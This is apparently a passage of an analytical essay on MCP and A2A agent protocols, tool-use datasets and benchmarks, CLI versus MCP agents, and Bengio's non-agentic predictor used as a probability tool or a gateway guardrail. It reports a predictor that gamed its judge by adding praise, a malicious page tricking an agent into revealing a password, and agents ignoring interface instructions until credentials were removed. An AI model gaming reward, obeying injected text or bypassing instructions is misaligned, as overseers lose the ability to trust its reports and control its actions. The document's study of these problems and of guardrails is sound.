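For a company with a new kind of assistant, getting Tencent's permission would be harder than writing the A2A code. With screen-reading, a newcomer needed no help from the app's owner, at least until the owner noticed. With A2A, Tencent decides who may connect and what they may ask for. Cheng reports that phone makers know their customers would sooner change phones than give up WeChat. Tencent's power comes from that network effect, so it would have much the same power with a different protocol.

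Phones could make the format itself harder to change, though. When MCP's maintainers rewrote their standard, much of the work fell to companies that run servers, which they can update in an afternoon. On a phone, the operating system, the assistant and the apps all have to change, and many people keep a phone for years after its maker stops updating it. If thousands of apps include A2A agents, app owners may have to support version 1.0 for as long as people use those phones.

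Liu (2026), in slides published by the web standards body W3C, shows how such a system could suit a less agentic assistant. Phone assistants from Oppo and Honor use A2A to reach services such as public transit. The assistant finds a service, sends it a query and shows the returned data on a card. The phone switches to the service itself only afterward, to carry out any action. Someone who just wants to know when the next bus leaves can stop at the card. If the user wants a ticket and confirms the purchase in the app, the assistant has only supplied information.

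## Benchmarks and training data made from MCP servers

A shared format can also change the models themselves. To teach a model to use tools, a developer needs descriptions of many tools, tasks that require them, and a way to run each call and record the reply. MCP servers all provide the descriptions and replies in the same format, so code that collects examples from one server can collect them from hundreds.

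This could create a feedback loop. More servers provide more training material, which makes agents better at using tools, and better agents give companies a reason to publish more servers. The loop would make agents harder to replace if they were the only systems that could learn from the material.

### 1.5 million examples from 495 servers

Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, built a public set of 1.5 million examples of models using MCP tools. They started in June 2025 with about 2,800 server descriptions from GitHub and Smithery. They kept the 871 servers they could reach over the internet without an access key for another service. Then they tested the tools and dropped servers that returned errors, which left 495.

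Five open-source language models read the tool descriptions and invented tasks, most of which needed one to three tools. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, rated each task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as realism and the difficulty of choosing the right tools. Three models then carried out the tasks that passed, using the real servers. The researchers discarded runs in which a tool failed, and had one of those three models, GPT-OSS-120B, judge whether the remaining runs completed the task without unnecessary steps. Kimi K2 helped write the tasks, graded them and carried some of them out, so the data may reflect its weaknesses.

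The researchers also paired some questions with the wrong tools, so that the correct response was to call no tool. These questions made up 40,000 of the 119,300 examples used to train three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The table gives scores in percent on two tests. BFCL V3 checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in its inputs, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

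| Model size | BFCL V3 before | BFCL V3 after | τ-bench before | τ-bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 58.3 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| 14 billion | 57.7 | 65.1 | 30.9 | 35.2 |
| 32 billion | 61.7 | 70.5 | 38.8 | 42.3 |

The largest model narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on BFCL. The gains were uneven, and the smallest model got worse at some simple single tool calls. Neither test was built on MCP, so some of what the models learned from MCP servers also applied to tools in other formats. Training on MCP data therefore doesn't tie a developer to MCP.

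Other developers use MCP servers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) presents an open framework for this. Its developers changed only the task specification to train agents for software engineering, research and general tool use, and all three agents improved.

### Training favors servers that anyone can use

Far fewer MCP tools are usable than are published. The survey *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracted 1.3 million tool specifications from source code, but *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) points out that most published servers don't start and respond without further work. The largest automatic repair project got 37,288 of 64,611 servers running well enough to study.

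Researchers also avoid servers that need an account or payment. For this reason, Xu and colleagues left out GitHub and Notion, two of the most useful services. *I-PTC* (2026) used only 90 of the 231 tasks in one popular test, and all 90 were in financial analysis or web search.

This selection probably favors tools that only read data. A model can look up share prices thousands of times in training without harming anyone, but no bank would let it practice on real payments. The MCP material that is easiest to use in training therefore teaches models to find information, a skill that a non-agentic system could also use.

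### How two benchmarks set and score a task

The 231-task test comes from *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Salesforce. The researchers wrote tasks for 11 real servers and rejected any that a model could do without the servers or solve consistently within five tries. Each task has a goal, some background and a list of available tools.

Programs check the results. Some check the format of the answer, some compare it with a fixed fact, and others fetch the correct answer when the test runs. If a task asks for the price of a future flight, for example, a program looks up the current price and compares it with the model's answer. A model completes a task only if it passes every check. GPT-5, the best model in August 2025, passed an average of 60 percent of the checks per task but completed only 44 percent of the tasks.

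Unfamiliar tools caused many of the failures. For example, the tool for share prices requires different start and end dates, but models often entered the same date for both. Extra tools also made tasks harder. When Luo and colleagues connected unrelated servers, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks fell from 22 to 11 percent. Adding tools can therefore make agents perform worse until hosts or models get better at choosing among them.

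MCP-Universe has become less common in model comparisons. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, listed only one MCP-Universe score in June 2026. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page tracks 27 models on a newer benchmark, described in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) and built from 36 real servers. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Experts wrote the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, spending 4.6 hours on each.

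In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising, and for the start date and locality of their own most engaging campaign from 2015 to 2023. The model is given twelve tools and needs three of them, none of which the user names: one to search an archive of research papers, one to find the advertising database in the user's Notion workspace, and one to query it.

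The correct answer consists of five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie for first place, their dates, and their localities. A judge model gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the task's score is the average:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A model passes if its coverage is at least 0.75. Scale AI shows two attempts at this task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaigns, so it scored (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4 and failed. GPT-5 got all five claims right. The judge scores only the final answer, so a model can call the tools in any order.

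Scale AI's leaderboard had these scores in late October 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 84.2% |

The margins of error are about two points either way, so the order of the top scores means little. LLM Reference also lists a score of 89.2 percent from a Meta model card. Small models have improved too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a Meta model that runs on a user's own device and scored 75.5 percent in Meta's own test.

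The older scores are much lower. Scale AI first reported 44.5 percent for GPT-5 and 7.2 percent for GPT-4o. But in April 2026 the company changed the judge, began retrying calls after temporary errors, and allowed more tool calls. These changes raised the score of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 62.3 to 69.8 percent. Under the new rules, Opus 5 scores 16 points higher than Opus 4.5, which is a fairer measure of progress over about a year.

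Bandi and colleagues also sorted some 6,900 failures from 20 models. About 37 percent were problems with the tool calls. In the rest, the model misunderstood the task, stopped too early or drew the wrong conclusion from its findings. Non-agentic systems also have to draw conclusions from evidence, so work on that problem would help them as well as agents.

MCP-Atlas tests for correct facts, so a system that only reads could in principle do well. It would need help choosing tools, because a host that picked them by a fixed rule couldn't anticipate a question about Castleman and an advertising campaign. Such a system couldn't do many of the tasks in MCP-Universe, which include editing code on GitHub and building 3D scenes.

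### Predicting what a call will return

Developers can use records of an agent's tool calls to train a predictor of what those calls will return, as well as to train agents to choose calls. The public half of Scale AI's MCP-Atlas includes a GitHub search for "assaultcube", a computer game, which returned ten repositories. A developer could hide that result and have a predictor estimate how many repositories the search will find. Toucan contains a huge number of similar calls and replies.

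*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model trained to predict the reply to a tool call from the call and the exchange so far. MCP is one of the seven areas it covers. For training data, the team took records of agents at work and removed the agents' reasoning, leaving only the calls and replies. Records of agents at work can therefore be fairly easy to turn into training data for this kind of model.

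The team tested the model on 2,170 real replies, about 13 percent of them from MCP tools. A judge model compared each prediction with the real reply for format, accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | MCP replies | Average of all seven areas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 57.9 | 47.7 |
| The same model after prediction training | 64.8 | 56.4 |
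| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 68.3 | 54.7 |
| The same model after prediction training | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 |

On MCP replies, the training helped the smaller Qwen model and made no difference to the larger one. GPT-5.4, which did not receive this training, did slightly better than either. Fewer than 5 percent of the examples in the final training stage came from MCP, which may partly explain these results.

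These scores are only a rough guide to how useful the model would be to someone who wants the truth. When a reply includes details the model couldn't know, such as the exact version of an installed program, the judge accepts any plausible value. That works for a simulator, but a doctor who asks what a patient's record contains needs the actual contents.

A predictor could give probabilities instead. Suppose it gives a probability p that a call will return a certain result, and o is 1 if the call does and 0 if it doesn't. A standard penalty is (p − o)². If the result occurs 70 percent of the time, a predictor that gives 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that gives 1 has an average of 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when p equals the actual frequency, and no judge is needed because the server's reply determines o.

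Doing without a judge would avoid a problem the Qwen Team ran into. During reinforcement learning, their model began adding praise to its predicted replies, such as a statement that an operation had gone perfectly, because this raised the judge's score. The team responded with stricter judging and used automatic right-or-wrong checks for a tenth of the reward. Training also rewarded something besides accuracy in Bengio and colleagues' classifier, which had double weight on one class.

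Records of tool calls also leave out some consequences. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file and returns nothing informative. A predictor trained on such replies might learn that the command succeeds without learning what it deleted. The developer would need to add a second call that lists the remaining files.

Records like these could be used to train a predictor on action tools that it can never use itself. For example, it could estimate what an agent's next call would destroy, which is information a guardrail needs.

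MCP servers could also help score forecasts about the outside world. More than half of the checking programs in MCP-Universe fetch live answers. A researcher could ask a predictor on Monday to forecast Friday's price for a flight, then run the checking program on Friday to check the forecast.

So far, though, the work on predicting tool replies has mostly been used to help agents. The Qwen Team used its model as a practice environment and told it to return errors or incomplete results, which made the agent's training harder. The agent then gained 12.3 points on MCPMark, another test of MCP tool use. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) lets an agent try out a plan on simulated tool replies before using the real tools. The earlier work reviewed in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also uses predictions to help agents plan and learn.

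A practical reason for this is that a simulator lets an agent practice deleting files or moving money, which it can't safely do on live servers. Predictors thus make up for the shortage of safe training data on actions, which strengthens the agents that a non-agentic system would have to compete with.

### Tool training before MCP

Researchers were already training models to use tools before Anthropic released MCP. Xu and colleagues list several projects from 2023, including ToolLLM, which covered more than 16,000 web interfaces. Toucan has just over 2,000 tools, so researchers hardly needed MCP to collect a large number of them.

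MCP made it easier to get real replies from real tools. Xu and colleagues compared Toucan with four earlier datasets. In one, a language model made up the tools' replies. In two others, the replies came from running the calls, but the tools were invented or taken from an existing benchmark. The fourth, from Nvidia, had 310,000 examples, but Nvidia had published little about how it produced them. Toucan is about five times as large as Nvidia's dataset, though some of the increase comes from cheaper and better language models, which wrote the tasks and carried them out.

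The models don't necessarily learn MCP itself. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues connected each model through its maker's tool-calling interface, and other software translated the calls into MCP. The model learned to choose a tool and fill in its inputs, a skill it would keep if another format replaced MCP.

MCP therefore probably sped up an existing trend. It likely helped university researchers and small companies most, since the largest AI companies can afford to build private practice environments. How much it helped is unclear, because Xu and colleagues compared their models with untrained versions rather than with versions trained on an equal amount of older tool data.

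The evidence is weakest for the last step in the loop, in which better agents lead companies to build more servers. Test scores and the use of MCP rose over the same period, but models also got much better at mathematics, where MCP plays little part. Companies might have built nearly as many servers even if agents had never been trained on MCP servers.

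## Agents that work without the protocols

A model that has learned to use tools through MCP can also use them in other ways. Many agents now write programs, type commands or click through websites, and some don't use MCP or A2A at all. If those agents do the same work about as well, the standards can't be what locks agents in.

### What a list of tools costs

The main complaint about MCP is that it fills up the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model has to read a tool's description before it can choose that tool. The model retains nothing between requests, so the host normally sends every description with each one.

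Suppose an agent has 100 tools, each with a 500-token description. The descriptions take up 50,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything, which is a quarter of a 200,000-token context window or 5 percent of a million-token one. If the job takes 20 requests, the model processes 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 tokens of descriptions. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual discount for repeated text at about 90 percent. With that discount, the descriptions would cost as much as 50,000 + 19 × 5,000 = 145,000 tokens at full price, but they would still take up just as much of the window.

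Real tool descriptions vary a lot in length. *DADL* (2026) measured about 142,000 tokens for 1,833 tools, or 77 each. According to Carey, in *Code Mode*, the internet company Cloudflare has an interface with over 2,500 operations that would take 1.17 million tokens as ordinary MCP tools, or nearly 470 each. That total was more than the largest models could hold at the time.

Tool results also use up context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of an agent asked to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript, then writes it out again as input to the Salesforce tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes copying it.

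*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP leaves open how much of the tool descriptions and results the model has to see, and that existing programs load everything. A flood predictor whose host picks the weather tool by a fixed rule reads no tool descriptions.

### Writing programs that call tools

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) proposed that models write code instead of calling tools one at a time. Cloudflare's software turns each MCP tool into a TypeScript function. The model writes a short program that uses these functions, and the program runs in a sandbox without internet access. Whenever the program calls a function, the host adds the credentials and sends an ordinary MCP request. The model sees only what the program prints, so a program could move the transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce without the model reading it.

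Varda and Pai think this works because models have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small number of artificial tool calls. Carey later applied the idea on the server side. Cloudflare's server offers just two tools, `search` and `execute`, and the model writes code for both. The table shows how many tokens the tool descriptions take.

| Example | Ordinary MCP | With code |
|---|---|---|
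| Anthropic's example | 150,000 | 2,000 |
| *DADL*, 1,833 tools | 142,000 | about 1,000 |
| Carey, over 2,500 operations | 1,170,000 | about 1,000 |

The saving on a whole job is smaller, because the model still has to search for the right functions and read about the ones it finds. A simpler alternative, tool search, keeps ordinary tool calls but loads only the descriptions that seem relevant. In an example from Carey's 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference, the search loaded about 2,100 tokens, and the tool the model used accounted for about 500 of them.

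Most models seem to be at least as accurate with code as with ordinary tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared the two methods on 14 models, and 11 did at least as well with code. When a job needed more than about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making the calls in the usual format, but it handled all 100 with code. However, somebody has to run and monitor a secure sandbox for the code, which ordinary tool calls don't need.

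These agents still use MCP underneath, and Varda and Pai replaced only the part that the model sees. They kept MCP because it gives every service the same way to connect, sign in and supply documentation, so an agent can use a server that the agent's developers have never heard of.

Cloudflare's two-tool design could make it harder to limit a predictor to read-only access, though. The same `execute` tool can look up a setting or delete it, so neither a read-only label nor a gateway that filters requests by tool name can separate lookups from deletions. The owner would instead have to give the predictor read-only permissions, which Cloudflare's server lets users choose when they connect.

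### The command line

Some agents skip MCP and use a command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer. To propose a change to a project on GitHub, an agent can type `gh pr create` and a few details. It needs no tool description because its training data contained years of manuals and examples.

Alier Forment and colleagues tested this with one job on GitHub. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied change, save it, open a request to merge it, and count the files in a folder. They tried seven agent programs and five models, and checked the project itself instead of relying on the agent's report. The two programs that didn't support MCP finished every run in the main test.

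Those two programs were also 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, but MCP doesn't explain the gap, because none of the programs had an MCP server attached in that comparison. When the researchers compared MCP with the command line, using the same program and model for both, MCP cost 0.43 to 29 times as much, with a median of 0.93. They concluded that the results varied too much to support a single answer. Part of the variation may come from how programs load tools. Four programs sent all 44 of GitHub's tool descriptions with every request. The fifth sent seven, fetched the others when needed, and used about a third as many tokens, though one program isn't enough to prove the cause.

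Two other tests made the tools themselves more alike. Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, built MCP and command-line versions of one tool for controlling a terminal and ran each version 30 times with Claude Code. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models identical actions in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, and changed only how the actions looked to the model. The table includes two of their results for Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba.

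| Test | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Zechner, success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Zechner, total cost | $19.95 | $19.45 |
| Alier Forment and colleagues, failed runs | 3 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Shi and colleagues, household score | 56.7 | 20.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, shopping score | 59.5 | 64.4 |

The choice of interface can matter a lot for a particular model on a particular job, but neither interface is consistently better. Zechner concluded that tool design matters more than the protocol.

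Agents don't always use MCP when it's available, either. In an earlier experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs and left other interfaces open. The agents used only the MCP tools in six runs and only typed commands in another six. Telling them which interface to use made little difference. The researchers had to remove the command line's credentials to keep agents from using it.

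GitHub is a favorable case for the command line, since it has a mature program that models know well. Many services have nothing similar.

### The screen

When a service has neither an MCP server nor a command-line program, an agent can operate its website or app as a person would. This is slower because the agent has to find the right button and check what happened after each click.

MCP can still help such an agent. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave MCP tools to models that could already operate a desktop without them, and most of them completed more tasks in fewer steps.

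### The argument over dropping MCP

Programmers were complaining about MCP by July 2025, when Armin Ronacher suggested in *Tools: Code Is All You Need* trying a GitHub task with MCP and then with the command line to compare how much context each used. That November, Willison (2025) said in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP with coding agents. *MCP Isn't Dead. We're Just Early* recounts how the complaint spread in early 2026. Peter Steinberger, who created the popular agent OpenClaw, called MCP a mistake and said bash, a standard command-line program, was better. Eric Holmes then published a longer argument for command lines.

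*MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026), a reply from a programmer who had also been skeptical, accepts that familiar command-line programs save tokens. But it argues that models aren't trained on a company's in-house programs, so they have to read the help text, which contains much the same information as an MCP schema. The reply finds little reason to run an MCP server on one's own computer, but supports MCP for organizations that run servers centrally. The server holds the secret keys, and each employee signs in to it separately. When someone leaves, the company cancels that person's sign-in and doesn't have to replace keys they might have copied. The company can also record which tools its agents use and where they fail.

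The argument about keys and records is stronger than the one about preventing damage. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out in May 2026 that an agent can't delete a company's servers if its account lacks permission, whichever interface it uses. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a commenter who went further and suggested that the ideal MCP might handle only sign-in.

In the same May thread, a commenter who runs OpenAI's work on MCP argued that it hardly matters whether models use the protocol directly, and said OpenAI might convert every MCP server to a command-line program or have models write code. The commenter thought MCP matters because nearly every company is building a server for it, including many that had never given outside software a way to connect. The commenter added that this argument had become much weaker now that OpenAI's coding agent could operate a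 browser and desktop. Another commenter compared MCP to the QWERTY keyboard layout.

MCP's maintainers at first thought clients, the programs that use MCP, should solve the context problem. In a March 2026 Hacker News thread, a commenter who identified as a Core Maintainer said that modern clients already used tool search, and called the complaint "just a trope". The commenter also worried about ordinary people being asked to install command-line programs with access to everything on their computers. Another commenter replied that tool search only helps in clients that have it, so someone who writes a simple agent still has to load every tool description.

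By August the maintainers had accepted part of the criticism. In the roadmap, Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a model connected to a server with a hundred tools pays for all of them before the user asks a question, and tends to choose worse as the list grows. The maintainers have started work on letting a server show a few tools first and reveal others as needed. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who contributes to MCP, doesn't think developers have to choose. "You clearly want both," he said of MCP and command lines in a talk described in Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*

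### If models can translate between any two interfaces

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that AI will make it much harder for any company to keep its users by refusing to connect with competitors. Language models can now match the fields in two data formats and write code to convert one to the other. If a platform doesn't let other programs connect, an agent can use the platform's website. Marro and Torr conclude that connecting services will become cheap and practically impossible to prevent, so users will be able to switch services or use several at once more easily.

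Cheap connectors also make a shared standard less valuable. In the example with twenty applications and 500 tools, a standard reduces the number of connectors from 10,000 to 520. The standard saves almost $19 million if each connector costs $2,000 to build, but only about $19,000 if a model can write each one for $2. These prices are invented and leave out the cost of checking and maintaining the code.

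The claim that platforms can't prevent access is less convincing. WeChat blocked assistants that operated its app through the screen, and phone makers ended up connecting on Tencent's terms. Marro and Torr expect some resistance of this kind. They mention terms of service that forbid automated access and a Cloudflare product that sends suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense.

Marro and Torr name other risks too. A malicious web page could trick an agent into giving away a password. A model could match the wrong fields and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and a small change to a website could break a connection in hard-to-trace ways. People who only supervise an agent may lose the ability to step in when it fails. Lock-in could also move from the platforms to the companies that supply agents. A large supplier could use its position to bargain with services, or steer users towards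 the ones that pay it. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents and models as the best defense, along with adapters that translate between MCP, A2A and whatever comes later.

### What users would still depend on

Format lock-in looks weak for agents. They can do the GitHub job through MCP, typed commands or GitHub's web interface, and ordinary software can convert an MCP server into a command-line program. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that laboratories are settling on MCP and A2A even as the way agents use them keeps changing. The sign-in arrangements would be harder to replace than the message format. If a company lets outside software connect only through an MCP server, a new agent needs the company's permission as well as software to translate the format.

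Supplier lock-in could increase or decrease. Easy translation helps a customer move its data and connections to another company's agent, unless a few suppliers become so large that services have to favor them.

A non-agentic newcomer can also benefit from cheap translation, but whether it avoids relying on an agent depends on when the translation happens. Marro and Torr count any system that handles language and uses outside tools or websites as an agent, so their translator is one. If it works while the newcomer is running, the combined system still contains an agent that chooses how to deal with outside software. It is safer to have a coding agent write each adapter in advance, let people test it, and then run it as ordinary code. The newcomer would then get its data without an agent involved at runtime.

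Testing matters more for a predictor than for many other programs, because a predictor's answers depend on the evidence it receives. If a model writes 500 adapters and gets a field wrong in 1 percent of them, five sources will give the predictor false information. An adapter that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius might never produce an error message. Screens are also a poor source for a predictor, because reaching the right page often requires logging in, clicking and filling in forms. A fixed script could follow these steps on one website, but it would break when the layout changed.

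None of this lets a predictor act. It could help with only two of the six steps in the GitHub job: finding the issue and counting the files.

Easier access could widen the agent's lead. In the earlier example with 50 connectors, 20 of them for taking actions, the agent scored 20 and the predictor 17. Suppose translation lets both systems reach 100 services, 40 of them for taking actions. The agent scores 10 + 20 = 30. The predictor can use only the other 60 and scores 12 + 12 − 1 = 23, so the gap grows from 3 points to 7.

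People can choose an agent because it does more for them without being locked in. Design lock-in begins when they can no longer easily go back to working without one, for instance because a company has dismissed the staff who used to place its orders. The company would still lack those staff if it dropped MCP for the command line.

Agents that write code may partly free companies from depending on agents. Anthropic describes agents that save a working program and use it again later, and such a program often doesn't need an agent to run it. A commenter in the March Hacker News thread argued that agents should do nothing but build ordinary, testable programs. If an agent has written a program that orders the same supplies every Monday, the company could have someone check it, then schedule it to run each week without an agent. The company would still need a person or an agent to fix the program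 when the supplier changed its website.

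## A non-agentic predictor connected through MCP and A2A

A scheduled program can place the same order every Monday, but it can't judge whether this Monday is different. Scientist AI, the non-agentic design from Bengio and colleagues, would supply that judgment without acting. Whether it could replace an agent depends partly on where a company connects it.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design combines a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that turns them into probabilities. If two theories fit the data equally well, the answer should reflect both.

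Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use these probabilities to choose experiments. If a result has a 90 percent chance under one theory and a 10 percent chance under its rival, testing for it will help tell the theories apart. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to serve as a guardrail on agents and to help build more capable AI, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

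*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests hidden facts that might matter, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

Suppose a water agency runs a dam above a town called Millbrook, which floods if the river rises above six meters. The agency wants to know how likely that is before Sunday night. The Explainer suggests that heavy rain upstream would matter. The Predictor gives heavy rain a 10 percent chance, and puts the chance of a flood at 11 percent with heavy rain and 1 percent without it. (The town and all its numbers are invented.) Together these give:

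0.10 × 0.11 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.02

If the Predictor answered 5 percent when asked directly, its two answers would conflict, and training penalizes such conflicts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether today's leading language models, which get no such training, are already consistent in this way. It also notes that earlier researchers found language models breaking simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

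Most training text records what somebody said, so the system would store "the mayor wrote that the levee is sound" and estimate the levee's condition separately. It would count only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements as observed facts. Bengio and colleagues want a model that explains what people say instead of imitating it, because a model that imitates people may also pick up their goals.

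Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. If the agency acts on a forecast and the town stays dry, the outcome can enter a later dataset as an ordinary observation, but it does not affect the training run that produced the forecast. A model therefore gains no advantage in training by steering events.

Bengio and colleagues turn this argument into a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

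chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training error, before training favors some models over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in 10,000. The paper gives arguments that both numbers are small, but no measurements. It also lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable statements, which is an important part of the design, but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

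### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components (LawZero, 2026).

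In September, Canada and Germany agreed to provide much more money. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the amount as CAN$300 million (US$216 million), though LawZero (2026) says "up to" that amount. The plans include a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

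LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that their first job will be to act as a guardrail for other companies' models, so in the near term LawZero plans to supplement agents. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that it might eventually produce a new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Until LawZero has a product, a company could try any of the arrangements below with an ordinary language model, but would have less reason to trust the probabilities.

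### A tool that returns a probability

The simplest way to connect a predictor is to put it behind an MCP server with one tool. The server could describe the tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "estimate_probability",
  "description": "Estimates the probability that a statement is true.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "statement": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A claim that someone could later check"
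      },
      "context": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "string" },
        "description": "Facts already known"
      },
      "action": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "An action to suppose someone takes"
      }
    },
    "required": ["statement"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": { "enum": ["estimate", "noprediction"] },
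      "probability": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 },
      "reasons": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "statement": { "type": "string" },
            "probability": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
          },
          "required": ["statement", "probability"]
        }
      }
    },
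    "required": ["status"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `statement` and `context` are the y and x of the 2026 paper. `action` is separate because supposing that someone acts is different from learning that they did. Dam operators tend to open the gates when they expect rain, so news that they have opened them suggests rain is coming. An operator who is still deciding needs to know only what opening the gates would do. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction by treating a supposed action as an intervention.

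The word `noprediction` is the paper's term for a withheld answer, and `reasons` lists the hidden facts behind an estimate so that a person can check them. For Millbrook, the server might return:

```json
{
  "status": "estimate",
  "probability": 0.02,
  "reasons": [
    {
      "statement": "Heavy rain will fall upstream before Sunday night",
      "probability": 0.10
    }
  ]
}
```

MCP already supports all of this. If a server declares an output schema, the Model Context Protocol's page on tools requires the server to return data that fits the schema.

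The agency still needs evidence that the number deserves trust. It could keep a record of the estimates and check them later. Of 1,000 unrelated statements that the predictor rated at 2 percent, about 20 should turn out to be true. A count of 15 or 25 could easily be due to chance, but 45 would show that something was wrong.

If an agent calls this tool, the predictor only supplements the agent and probably makes it more useful. A web form or a spreadsheet could send the same request without an agent. The main attraction for the predictor's maker is that people who already use an MCP host could add the tool without waiting for a new connector.

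### A check on an agent's calls

Suppose the agency has an agent that runs the dam through an action tool called `release_water`. A gateway, a program between the agent and the dam's server, could hold each call while it queries the predictor for the probability of a flood if the release goes ahead (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀).

The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the two as log-odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

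excess = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The gateway blocks the call if the excess is above a limit. If the agency sets the limit at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the gateway blocks any release that more than doubles the odds of a flood.

| Proposed release | Flood risk without it | Flood risk with it | Excess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3% | 0.42 | Passed |
| Large | 2% | 6% | 1.14 | Refused |

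A comparison makes sense here because the town has some risk of flooding whatever the agent does. But the rule limits rare harms more tightly than likely ones. It blocks a release that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million, but allows one that raises it from 40 to 50 percent. It can also miss harm that builds up, because two releases that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would pass separately, though together they multiply the odds by 2.25. To catch this, the gateway would have to compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed time, such as the start of the day.

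MCP already supplies much of what the gateway needs. Every call gives the tool's name and inputs in the same format. According to the page on tools, a server's developer can also have chosen inputs copied into the HTTP headers if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The gateway could then pass very small releases without opening the message or running the predictor. When it refuses a release, it can return an ordinary tool error giving the reason, and the agent can propose a smaller release.

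Someone still has to turn each call into a statement about harm. This is fairly easy for the dam, because the agency already knows which river level floods the town. It is much harder for a tool that sends email or edits a customer's record, because the harm depends on the content. A company with hundreds of action tools would need many of these statements. A language model could write them, but people would have to check them.

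The safety argument from Bengio and colleagues also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This matters to the agency because a predictor with hardly any data on dam failures could approve a disastrous release even without a hidden goal.

The agent still runs the dam in this arrangement, and the guardrail, LawZero's first product, may increase the use of agents. An agency that would otherwise not let an agent operate the gates might agree to it if a predictor checked every call. The guardrail would also get predictors approved and connected inside companies that use agents, which would help if those companies later wanted to give agents less of their work.

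### The model inside the host

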